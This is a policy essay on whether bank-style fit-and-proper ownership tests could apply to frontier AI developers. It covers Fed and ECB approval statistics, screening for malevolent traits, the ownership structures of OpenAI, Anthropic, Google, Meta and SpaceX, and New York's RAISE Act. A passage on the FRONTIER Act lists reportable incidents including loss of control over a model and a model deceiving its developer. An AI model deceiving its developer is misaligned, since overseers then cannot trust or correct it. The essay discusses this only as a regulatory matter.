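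From 2020 to 2025, the Federal Reserve dealt with 5,272 applications of every type, from mergers to new branches. It denied three, and applicants withdrew 270, about one in twenty. The figures for 2020 to 2022 come from its *Banking Applications Activity Semiannual Report* (2024), and the later ones from its *Bank Applications and M&A*.

The Federal Reserve counted 135 successful change-in-control notices at community banks in 2025, but it does not report how many notices failed. The successful ones took a median of 115 days, compared with 35 days for applications of all kinds. The 115 days include the time buyers took to complete their files, so officials did not necessarily miss the 60-day limit.

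Denials are rare partly because applicants withdraw first, as they often do with bank charters. Federal Reserve staff who intend to recommend a denial generally warn the applicant, under the policy in *SR 14-2/CA 14-1*. In the second half of 2014, the Federal Reserve reviewed 681 proposals and applicants withdrew 52, according to Mondaq's *US Federal Reserve Board Releases Semiannual Report on Banking Applications Activity*. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Details Approvals, Withdrawals of Applications* (2015) reported that applicants withdrew 17 of the 52 after staff told them approval was unlikely. If the same proportion held from 2020 to 2025, about 90 applicants withdrew to avoid a refusal, 30 times the number of formal denials. The proportion may have changed since 2014, and applicants often give no reason for withdrawing.

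European figures follow the same pattern. The authorities in the EBA review received 839 complete applications for qualifying holdings in 2019 and 2020. They opposed four and approved 53 with conditions or similar requirements, while buyers withdrew 64. Several authorities confirmed that they preferred "moral suasion" to a formal refusal. One buyer withdrew because he could not supply enough information in time, and later applied again. Another would not put in the extra capital that supervisors wanted, and a third withdrew because of the pandemic.

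In 2025, the ECB received 110 notices of new or larger qualifying holdings, and buyers withdrew three after a negative assessment. Banks also notified it of 1,672 proposed managers and board members at the large banks it supervises directly, and withdrew 30 of them after the ECB signalled that it might refuse them. Allen & Overy's *ECB publishes annual report on banking supervisory activities in 2021* reports 12 such withdrawals in 2019, 22 in 2020 and 52 in 2021, when they made up only 2% of the year's candidates.

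The number of refusals therefore understates how often supervisors stop somebody, but even with withdrawals included, most applicants get through. Some of the people the tests are meant to stop may never apply. A buyer with something to hide can stay at 9.9%, choose another industry or, like BCCI, have somebody respectable apply instead. Many European authorities also meet buyers before they file, and a buyer who gives up after such a meeting may not appear in the statistics.

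Leniency would also produce high approval rates. A supervisor short of staff, or afraid of losing in court, may approve a doubtful buyer, and two authorities told the EBA that a lack of resources affected how promptly or thoroughly they worked. But approval rates may also be high because many applicants are harmless. Of the 839 European applications, 156 came from companies reorganising holdings within their own group. To tell these explanations apart, regulators would have to follow approved owners for years and count how many harmed their firms, but the published figures don't cover what happened after the decision.

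When a buyer withdraws quietly, a court has no reasoned decision to review. The EBA found that once supervisors expect a buyer to fail one criterion, they may not examine the others thoroughly. The refusal of YH at Warburg was unusually informative because she insisted on a decision and then sued.

### Whether a record predicts misconduct

Vetting by record makes sense only if people who have behaved badly are more likely to do so again. Some of the best evidence comes from American financial advisers, who are numerous enough to study statistically. Egan, Matvos and Seru's *Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* compares advisers with and without a record of misconduct, using data on all advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015.

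About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. A record raised the chance of new misconduct in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or by 1.9 points after adjusting for other differences between advisers.

A record of misconduct is a warning, but a weak basis for predicting what one person will do. The figures imply that roughly 3% of advisers with a record commit new misconduct in a given year. The share is higher over a career. Depending on the version of the study, between a quarter and a third of advisers with a record had offended more than once.

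By the same figures, a regulator who barred every adviser with a record would still miss roughly two-thirds of new misconduct. If the 7% of advisers with records offend at five times the average rate, they commit about 35% of new misconduct, and advisers with clean records commit the rest.

Even the link between old and new offences may be somewhat weaker than it looks, because employers and customers probably watch an adviser with a record more closely and catch more of his offences. The results also apply imperfectly to owners, since advisers have clients who can complain, while a wealthy buyer may never have held a job in which anyone could report him. Regulators had little to find in Greg Lindberg's past when he bought his insurers in 2014.

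Employers responded to misconduct unevenly. About half of the advisers who committed an offence lost their jobs, yet at some of the largest firms more than 15% of advisers had a record of misconduct. This is a reason for caution about the British proposals to leave more vetting to firms, although a bank is likely to vet a senior manager more carefully than a brokerage vets one of thousands of advisers.

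### Why most warnings are false

Unfit buyers are rare, so even a fairly good test produces mostly false warnings. In a hypothetical example, a regulator reviews 1,000 buyers, 10 of whom are unfit. The test catches six of them and wrongly flags 50 fit buyers, so 50 of the 56 warnings are false.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Fit | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 56 | 944 | 1,000 |

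The test clears about 95% of fit buyers, but only six of the 56 buyers it flags, or about one in nine, are unfit. Fit buyers are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. Passing the test lowers the chance that a buyer is unfit from one in 100 to one in 236.

If the regulator refused all 56, it would turn away 50 fit buyers to stop six unfit ones. That would be worthwhile if an unfit owner did more than about eight times as much harm as a mistaken refusal (50 divided by 6). An owner like Lindberg would easily do that much harm. It is less clear that an unfit buyer of a 12% stake in a small bank with a strong majority shareholder would.

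A regulator can do better by treating a flag as a reason to investigate, provided the investigation finds new evidence. Suppose officials trace the money and call former business partners of all 56 flagged buyers. They still suspect five of the six unfit buyers and clear 45 of the 50 fit ones. That leaves ten buyers under suspicion, half of them unfit.

The ECB appears to treat most concerns about managers as problems to fix rather than grounds for refusal. In 2025 it identified a concern in 40.85% of assessments, but it attached conditions, obligations or recommendations to only 9.15% of decisions, and fewer than 2% of candidates withdrew under threat of refusal. The most common concerns were about time for the job, experience and conflicts of interest. A bank can often fix these by having the candidate give up another directorship or arranging training, but it can do little about a candidate's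 dishonesty.

The ratio of false warnings to correct ones rises as the problem becomes rarer. If only one buyer in 1,000 were unfit and the test had the same error rates, about one in 85 flagged buyers would actually be unfit. This matters for any attempt to screen for unusual and extreme personalities.

### A dangerous owner with a clean record

Suppose Anna Keller enjoys humiliating people who depend on her, and wants a bank for the power it would give her. She has no convictions, pays her debts, made her money honestly and answers every question truthfully. American regulators would check her fingerprints, her career and the source of her funds, and find nothing wrong. European supervisors might come across press reports about how she treated her staff, but they would have to explain why this counted against her as a bank owner. If she applied for a senior post at a British bank, her references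 might not mention how she treated her staff.

None of these tests allows regulators to refuse a buyer for wanting power. Regulators ask what the buyer plans to do with the firm, and a buyer who declines to sign a commitment to remain passive presumably wants some influence over it.

Financial regulation can defensibly leave personality out of these tests, because a cruel owner who leaves the bank's money alone may never harm a depositor. The case for assessing personality is stronger if cruel or manipulative people are also more likely to cheat or gamble with other people's money, and stronger still where an owner's power extends well beyond money.

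Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that people with extreme forms of four traits could do enormous harm as political leaders, as heads of important companies or in control of advanced AI. The traits are Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. They also cite research linking psychopathy to extreme risk-taking, and both psychopathy and Machiavellianism to high-stakes lying, which would concern a bank supervisor too.

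Their main historical evidence is the record of dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They concede that political instability and extremist ideology may explain much of what happened, and that historians may notice malevolent traits more readily in leaders who caused great harm. They describe the evidence as fairly weak that malevolent leaders contribute to wider dangers such as great-power war.

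According to Althaus and Baumann, doctors usually diagnose conditions such as psychopathy in people who have committed a crime or whose lives have gone badly wrong. A callous person with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and has strong reasons to appear kind. One widely used checklist for psychopathy has 20 items in two groups. The first covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and a lack of guilt, and the second covers impulsiveness, angry outbursts and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people probably score high on the first group and low on the second.

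A fit-and-proper test is much better at stopping impulsive applicants than disciplined ones, because impulsive people are more likely to have the convictions, unpaid debts and dismissals that regulators look for. Someone who had planned for years to gain control of a bank would also have had time to keep a clean record.

### Whether regulators could test character

Most psychological measures of these traits use interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that are hard to manipulate. They consider asking former colleagues and friends, but a manipulative person may have charmed, bribed or frightened them. They also consider measuring brain activity, which would first need considerable scientific progress.

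They compare such screening to a top-secret security clearance. Investigators interview a candidate's former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, review medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes use a lie detector. This goes much further than the vetting of bank owners. A clearance investigator might hear how Keller treats people, but a bank supervisor checking her record and finances probably would not.

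Security clearances intrude deeply into private life, and Althaus and Baumann accept that tests of character carry dangers too. A government could falsely label its opponents psychopaths. Applicants could lose a post because of a trait they cannot change, without having done anything wrong. A personality score would also give officials a new way to reject people they disliked, shortly after the OCC and FDIC restricted the use of reputation because it could be abused in that way. If a president's appointees had to run the test on the president's company, as the OCC had to review World Liberty, few outsiders would trust the result.

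*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence*, a reply published about four years later, argues for starting with imperfect tests because noisy screening is probably better than none. Employers could use the tests as one factor among several, or reject anyone above a fixed score. The essay suggests trying them first in less risky settings, such as smaller AI companies. It notes that American agencies use lie detectors widely even though one estimate puts their accuracy at only 77% to 95%.

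Given those figures, a fixed cut-off is harder to defend than using a test to prompt further inquiry. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are lying and the machine is right 95% of the time for both liars and honest people, it flags nine or ten liars and about 50 honest applicants. At 77% accuracy, it flags about eight liars and 228 honest applicants. In both cases, an agency that rejected everyone flagged would be rejecting mostly honest applicants.

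William McAuliffe, who wrote his doctorate on how people disguise their good and bad traits in tests, was more pessimistic in a comment on the essay. He had expected better behavioural experiments and analysis of people's writing to help, but concluded that measures that are harder to fake are also much noisier, so the easily faked ones can predict an individual's behaviour better despite their bias. He thought a measure people could not fake would give a strong signal only with unacceptable intrusion, such as collecting, without permission, everything a person had written online.

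Another commenter answered that researchers could combine several hard-to-fake measures, provided their errors were unrelated. The regulator's second check on its 56 flagged buyers relies on the same principle. The commenter also pointed to covert integrity tests, in which police officers face a staged temptation without knowing it is a test. Regulators could hardly set up a fake bank to test whether Keller would loot it. The closest they can come is to use the review to ask her questions they already know the answers to and see whether she tells the truth.

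The commenters also disagreed about surveying past associates. One suggested that a survey would expose some people with these traits, because they often cannot hide them for long and have to keep changing their social circles. The reply was that surveys work less well on the powerful, because colleagues who fear retaliation will hold back. By the time someone is rich enough to buy a bank, many of the people who know them best may depend on them for money or work.

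Expensive tests are more affordable when there are few posts to fill. But having so few also makes it hard to find out how often a test is wrong, since a few dozen owners would produce too few bad cases to learn from. Researchers would have to calibrate the test on other people, and Althaus and Baumann warn that the obvious group, diagnosed psychopaths, differs from the undiagnosed people they most want to find.

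## Who would need approval at frontier AI developers

Few people or companies would need vetting as large owners of the leading American AI developers. The table applies the 10% test used for banks to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. SpaceX is included because it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

| Developer | Holder | Share of capital | Votes or other control | Reaches 10% by |
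|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints and removes the whole board | Capital, and controls the board |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% | Cannot appoint directors | Capital |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | About 11% | Cannot appoint directors | Capital |
| Anthropic | Company owned by the seven founders | None through its special share | 50.1% | Votes |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of seven directors | Neither, but controls the board |
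| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6% | None | Capital |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4% | None | Capital |
| Google | Larry Page | About 6% | About 27% | Votes |
| Google | Sergey Brin | Just under 6% | About 25% | Votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13.5% | About 61% | Both |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 82% | Both |

The Anthropic figures are as of its public listing on 19 November 2026, and Musk's figures are from the months before SpaceX listed that summer. OpenAI published its percentages when it restructured in October 2025, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, reported its stake two months later. OpenAI has raised more money since, so all three percentages will have changed. The Google and Meta figures are approximate and based on the companies' 2025 filings.

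An EU bank supervisor would require approval for a holding of 10% of either capital or votes, which covers every holder except the trust. The trust would need approval because of its influence over management. American bank regulators look at each class of voting shares. At Anthropic, they would not require approval from Amazon and Google, whose shares have no votes, but would require it from the trust, because it holds all of a class that elects directors.

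### Votes with little capital behind them

Super-voting shares account for the gaps between ownership and voting power at Google, Meta and SpaceX. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share none. Page owns roughly 390 million Class B shares and a similar number of Class C shares, which together come to about 6% of the company. His Class B shares carry about 3.9 billion of some 14.4 billion votes, or 27%. Brin owns slightly fewer of each class. Together they have a narrow majority of the votes, so a bank regulator would want to know whether they act in concert. At Warburg, the ECB inferred that shareholders were acting in concert from shared posts and a record of voting the same way. Zuckerberg has a majority at Meta by himself, so the question does not arise there.

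Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger still. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that he held about 42% of the equity. By May he owned 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 12.3% of the ordinary Class A shares, according to investingLive (2026). Fortune (2026) put his share of the votes after the listing at roughly 82.4%. About 81.1 percentage points of that come from Class B, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its listing document.

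Class B holders also elect a majority of the board as a separate group, whatever their share of the total vote. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected that this right lasts as long as a single Class B share exists (CII, 2026). Whoever held the last share could choose 51% of the directors with almost no money invested in the company.

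Anthropic has separated votes from capital most completely. Just before it went public, it issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally and no claim on profits. By comparison, the share that carried 51% of the votes at Warburg represented 0.01% of the capital.

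Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon's stake implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, which gives each founder around 1.8% and all seven nearly 13%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all did so, they would together hold about 2.5% of the capital and the same 50.1% of the votes, because new shares cannot dilute Class F.

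No founder controls the Class F share alone. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. But an arrangement to vote one share together is a very clear case of acting in concert, so a bank supervisor would probably treat each founder as holding the full 50.1% and vet all seven. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining at the company. If only three remained, two would be a majority and could direct more than half of Anthropic's general vote without either having bought more shares.

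Those votes elect only three of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, though one of those seats requires additional approval. Anthropic created the trust to bring in financially disinterested trustees from fields such as AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have their own class of shares, which votes on only a few matters.

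The trust currently has four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is vacant. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The people who choose most of the board could therefore change completely over a few years without any shares changing hands. A test triggered by share purchases would not apply to such a change, but one triggered by appointments, like the British regime for senior managers, would apply if it covered trustees.

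OpenAI has a similar arrangement, backed by a larger economic stake. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that began the company, appoints the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. Sam Altman, the chief executive, received no shares in the 2025 restructuring, so a test based on his own holding would not cover him. But he sat on the boards of both the foundation and the business. If OpenAI were an American insurer and the foundation its buyer, the foundation would have to supply a personal history for each of its directors, including Altman.

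### Large stakes without votes

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. All of it is Class N stock, which shares in profits but has no general vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all, but a cap limits how many it can convert. For American banks, the FDIC treats buying a convertible security as buying the shares, but these shares would still have no votes.

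Non-voting stock works somewhat like the passivity commitments that index funds give to bank regulators, except that the holder has no votes to misuse. The holder can still have influence by other means. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee.

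Google has also agreed to finance Anthropic. It still had $20 billion to provide under certain conditions, and its purchase of $10 billion of shares in November used up half of that. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, for instance over what happens if Anthropic fails to pay rent. He adds that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

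Anthropic warned investors that the three cloud companies are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that it could not fully anticipate the resulting conflicts of interest. When the British PRA decides whether a small shareholder has significant influence over a bank, it considers whether that shareholder supplies the bank with an important service. By that standard, Amazon and Google would have trouble arguing that they were passive. But an owner test would not cover a supplier with no shares. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios, but does not appear among its large shareholders.

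Class N shares generally become ordinary voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Anna Keller bought Google's entire stake, she would acquire votes that Google never had, and the sale would be the natural time for a review. If she instead bought 12% of the Class A shares, she would have only about 6% of the general vote, because all Class A shares together carry 49.9%. An American bank regulator would consider her 12% of the class, but a regulator that measured only her share of all votes would not require her to get approval.

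More people could need approval if regulators also count indirect ownership. Alphabet owns Google, which holds 13.4% of Anthropic, and Page and Brin control Alphabet if regulators treat them as acting together. They could then need approval at Anthropic as well as Google, although the two compete. Google also holds about 5% of SpaceX (Mullick, 2026, *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO*), which is below the 10% threshold.

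State-linked investors have also mostly stayed below 10%. MGX, the Emirati firm that used World Liberty's stablecoin to invest in Binance, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It was one of many investors in each funding round, and none of its reported stakes is close to 10%. A state that spread its money across several funds would be harder to identify. New York's regulators had this problem when they tried to establish who was behind Anbang's 39 shareholders.

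### New York's disclosure statement

The same regulator, New York's Department of Financial Services, will soon collect some information about who owns AI developers. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office inside the department. Section 1428 of the General Business Law requires "large frontier developers" to file a disclosure statement with that office.

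*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, explains that a frontier developer is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that it counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Such a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and it must pay a share of the office's running costs.

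Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a private developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer, or one with a publicly traded ultimate parent, must list only current owners of 50% or more.

Asking less of public companies makes some sense, because US securities law already requires shareholders to report stakes above 5% of a listed company's voting stock. But those rules do not cover non-voting stock, and a 50% threshold is very high compared with the 10% at which a bank regulator would begin asking questions.

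The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. At a private company, a new 5% owner would probably trigger a renewal. At a public company, a buyer could acquire 49% without triggering one, because the developer doesn't have to report holdings of that size.

A company that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. According to Wiley's briefing, failing to file the statement also counts as a violation, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day. For companies of this size, the bar on operating in New York without a statement is a greater threat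 than any of the fines.

Section 1428 does not let the office refuse an owner. Buyers do not have to file fingerprints, a personal history or an account of where their money came from, and they do not need approval before buying. If Keller had a fraud conviction and bought 12% of a private developer, the company would only have to list her name to comply.

### Which owners New York would learn about

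The result depends on what it means to "beneficially own" an "interest" of a given size, which the section does not define. Federal securities rules treat people as beneficial owners of shares if they have the power to vote or sell them. That would suggest counting votes, but an "interest" in a company could equally mean a share of its capital. The table shows the outcome under each reading, assuming the developer files as a whole group rather than through a subsidiary.

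| Holder | If "interest" means capital | If "interest" means votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, while OpenAI is private | Listed | Probably listed |
| Microsoft and SoftBank, while OpenAI is private | Listed | Depends on the votes their shares carry |
| Anthropic's founders' company | Left out | Listed |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Left out | Probably left out |
| Amazon and Google, as owners of Anthropic | Left out | Left out |
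| Page and Brin | Left out | Left out, unless counted together |
| Zuckerberg | Left out | Listed |
| Musk | Left out | Listed |

If only capital counts, New York would not learn of any individual who controls a public developer, since even Musk's economic stake is below half. If votes count, the statement would name Musk, Zuckerberg and the company through which Anthropic's founders vote, but not necessarily the founders themselves. Page and Brin would appear only if the office added their votes together, and section 1428 has no rule on acting in concert.

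The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but it might not be covered on either reading because it has no economic stake and no general vote. It would be covered only if the office treated the power to choose directors as an interest of 50% or more.

A filing may reveal even less when the developer is a subsidiary. The public-company rule covers people who own half of "the large frontier developer" itself. If Alphabet filed through Google, the subsidiary that runs its AI business, the filing could name Alphabet as the 100% owner and no one above it. Bank regulators trace ownership up to the person at the top, but section 1428 does not specify how far up a developer must go.

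Going public can reduce what a developer has to tell the state. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the law takes effect. Had it stayed private, it would have had to name Amazon and Google on the capital reading. The public has lost little in this case, because Anthropic's prospectus disclosed both stakes. The same change could apply to OpenAI, which had filed a confidential draft of its listing document by June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Once OpenAI listed, neither Microsoft nor SoftBank would be close to the 50% threshold.

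The office could close some of these gaps itself. The statement must contain all the information the office requires, and Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the department can write regulations and ask for more than the act lists. The office could ask who votes a founders' share or who serves as a trustee. It might not publish the answers, because the section only requires it to publish a list of the developers that have filed. California's comparable law requires no ownership filing. Both states also face an executive order from President Trump that contemplates lawsuits against state AI laws.

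### The attorneys general and OpenAI

The closest any official has come to approving the control of an AI developer is the 2025 review of OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and state attorneys general oversee charities to make sure they use their assets for their stated purpose. To turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the plan in court.

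In October 2025, after more than a year of talks, attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring, but attached conditions. OpenAI's foundation kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

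The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even if it meets the company's own release criteria. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings, but cannot be a director of the company.

OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board. Without some separation, the same people would oversee and run the company. The company must give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance, and it promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

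Like an insurance commissioner negotiating with a buyer, the two officials acted before the change took place and used the possibility of an objection to obtain terms about how the controlling owner would behave. However, they did not judge whether any person was fit to control OpenAI. They published no findings on the integrity or finances of the foundation's directors, of Altman, or of Microsoft and SoftBank as investors. They also did not require future buyers of a large stake to apply for approval. The duty to give notice would allow Jennings or her successor to go to court before a change in governance took effect, but an investor could buy 12% from another shareholder without changing the governance.

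The two officials could demand these terms because a charity controlled OpenAI. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic did not begin as charities, so no attorney general could set conditions on that basis for Zuckerberg's votes, Musk's Class B shares or the founders' share at Anthropic.

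## Whether a fitness test could work for AI firms

Vetting the owners of every frontier developer would need a broader legal basis than the charity law behind the OpenAI agreement. In finance, fit-and-proper tests rely on a licence that officials can withhold, a permanent supervisor, a clear definition of the firms covered, a record of past harms, and a power over shareholders' votes. As of December 2026, American AI law comes close to a clear definition of covered firms and has the beginnings of a supervisor and a record of harms, but it provides no licence and no power over votes.

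### What AI law already provides

A regulator's objection to a bank's owner carries weight because the bank cannot operate without its charter. No American authority licenses AI developers in this way. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. New York's disclosure statement comes closer to a license, but the state's new AI office has no stated power to reject a complete and truthful statement.

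That office could become a permanent supervisor. It can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The nearest federal equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models developers submit voluntarily. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that it needs at least $100 million a year.

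The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, who would therefore be no more independent of the president than the head of the OCC was in the World Liberty case. The bill would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

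Defining the firms is the easiest part. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is "large" if it has trained a frontier model and, over the previous 36 months, has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Affiliates' figures count towards both totals, so a company could not avoid these thresholds by splitting itself in two.

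Bank supervisors can study hundreds of failures when deciding what to ask a buyer, but AI officials have almost nothing comparable. New York's law creates channels for reporting safety incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and the FRONTIER Act would require federal reports. The bill's incidents include theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer. Officials would learn of an owner's role from these reports only if someone mentioned it, for instance by noting that a shareholder had pressed for an early release.

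Neither New York's law nor the bill would let officials suspend a shareholder's votes. Under the bill, a developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model in an emergency. An owner could still choose the directors after either measure.

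### Reviews of models

Trump's order deals only with models and provides no check on a developer's shareholders. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

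Ten days after Trump signed it, the government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, showing that it could stop a model without a licensing law. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

Sexton wants mandatory vetting to replace such improvised decisions. Before each release, CAISI or a government-licensed private auditor, known as an independent verification organisation, would decide whether the model was safe. A model that failed could not go on sale. The proposal does not include a check on who owns the developer.

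The FRONTIER Act also relies on private auditors and sets something close to a fit-and-proper test for them. They would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, report their sources of funding and audit their own leadership. An auditor would lose its licence if a later change compromised its independence, which is a form of continuing suitability requirement. The bill has no such test for the people who control the developers. The closest it comes is requiring auditors to assess the governance of very large developers.

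None of the 11 AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

It makes sense to start with models, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whoever owns the company. Officials can also test a model directly, but they can only infer what an owner will do. One existing federal review covers owners, but only foreign ones. The committee that cleared Anbang's purchase on national security grounds could not review an American's purchase of 12% of an AI developer.

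### A standards body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body for frontier AI. He would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that industry should provide most of the money and the board should include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

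The body would set benchmarks, and any developer whose model reached them would count as a frontier lab. Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would also encourage labs to follow good practices, including "vetting key personnel". Hassabis does not say who would do this vetting or by what standard, and he does not mention owners.

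Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead wants a federal agency that could block a model's release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulators, so a private body under another department would probably need an act of Congress.

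FINRA itself vets owners. Under its *1017. Application for Approval of Change in Ownership, Control, or Business Operations*, a brokerage must apply for approval at least 30 days before a purchase that would give one person 25% or more of its equity. It must name the buyer, state the size of the stake and explain where the money comes from. FINRA's staff can demand an interview and more documents, and must give a written decision with reasons. If they have not decided after 180 days, the brokerage can ask FINRA's board to order a decision.

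Under FINRA's *1014. Department Decision*, staff judge whether the brokerage and its people can meet standards that include "high standards of commercial honor". They look at regulatory sanctions, criminal cases, lawsuits by investors, and dismissals for breaking securities rules. Some of these create a presumption against approval, which the applicant can rebut. A felony conviction disqualifies a person from the industry for ten years unless FINRA makes an exception. If a would-be owner has had a criminal case decided against them in the past five years, the brokerage must generally consult FINRA even if the stake is below 25%.

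Keller could complete the purchase once the 30 days had passed without waiting for the decision, though FINRA could restrict the brokerage's business in the meantime. If FINRA refused and the appeals failed, the brokerage would normally have 60 days to unwind the deal, apply again or leave the industry. FINRA's *Changes of Ownership or Control* describes this process as requiring advance notice but not prior approval.

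Letting a buyer take over before the review ends would suit AI developers badly. A rejected buyer can return a brokerage's shares with little lasting damage, but one who had spent several months inside an AI developer could keep any secrets she had learned. FINRA's threshold is also based on equity rather than votes, so it would cover Musk at SpaceX but miss Zuckerberg, whose control of Meta comes from his votes. FINRA is revising its rules on membership applications and planned to send the first changes to the SEC by the end of 2026.

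### Regulating companies rather than models

A test for owners makes most sense if officials already supervise the company. Bank supervisors ask who owns a bank because an owner can change how the whole bank behaves, while drug regulators approve one drug at a time and have little reason to ask who owns the manufacturer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI resembles banking more than medicine, because its products change constantly and a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky.

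Rules for models usually apply only to those trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold that California legislators proposed in 2024, yet outperformed many frontier models at coding. Such rules also don't cover dangers elsewhere in the company. A developer might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or secretly abolish an internal safeguard against such failures, which a controlling owner is well placed to do.

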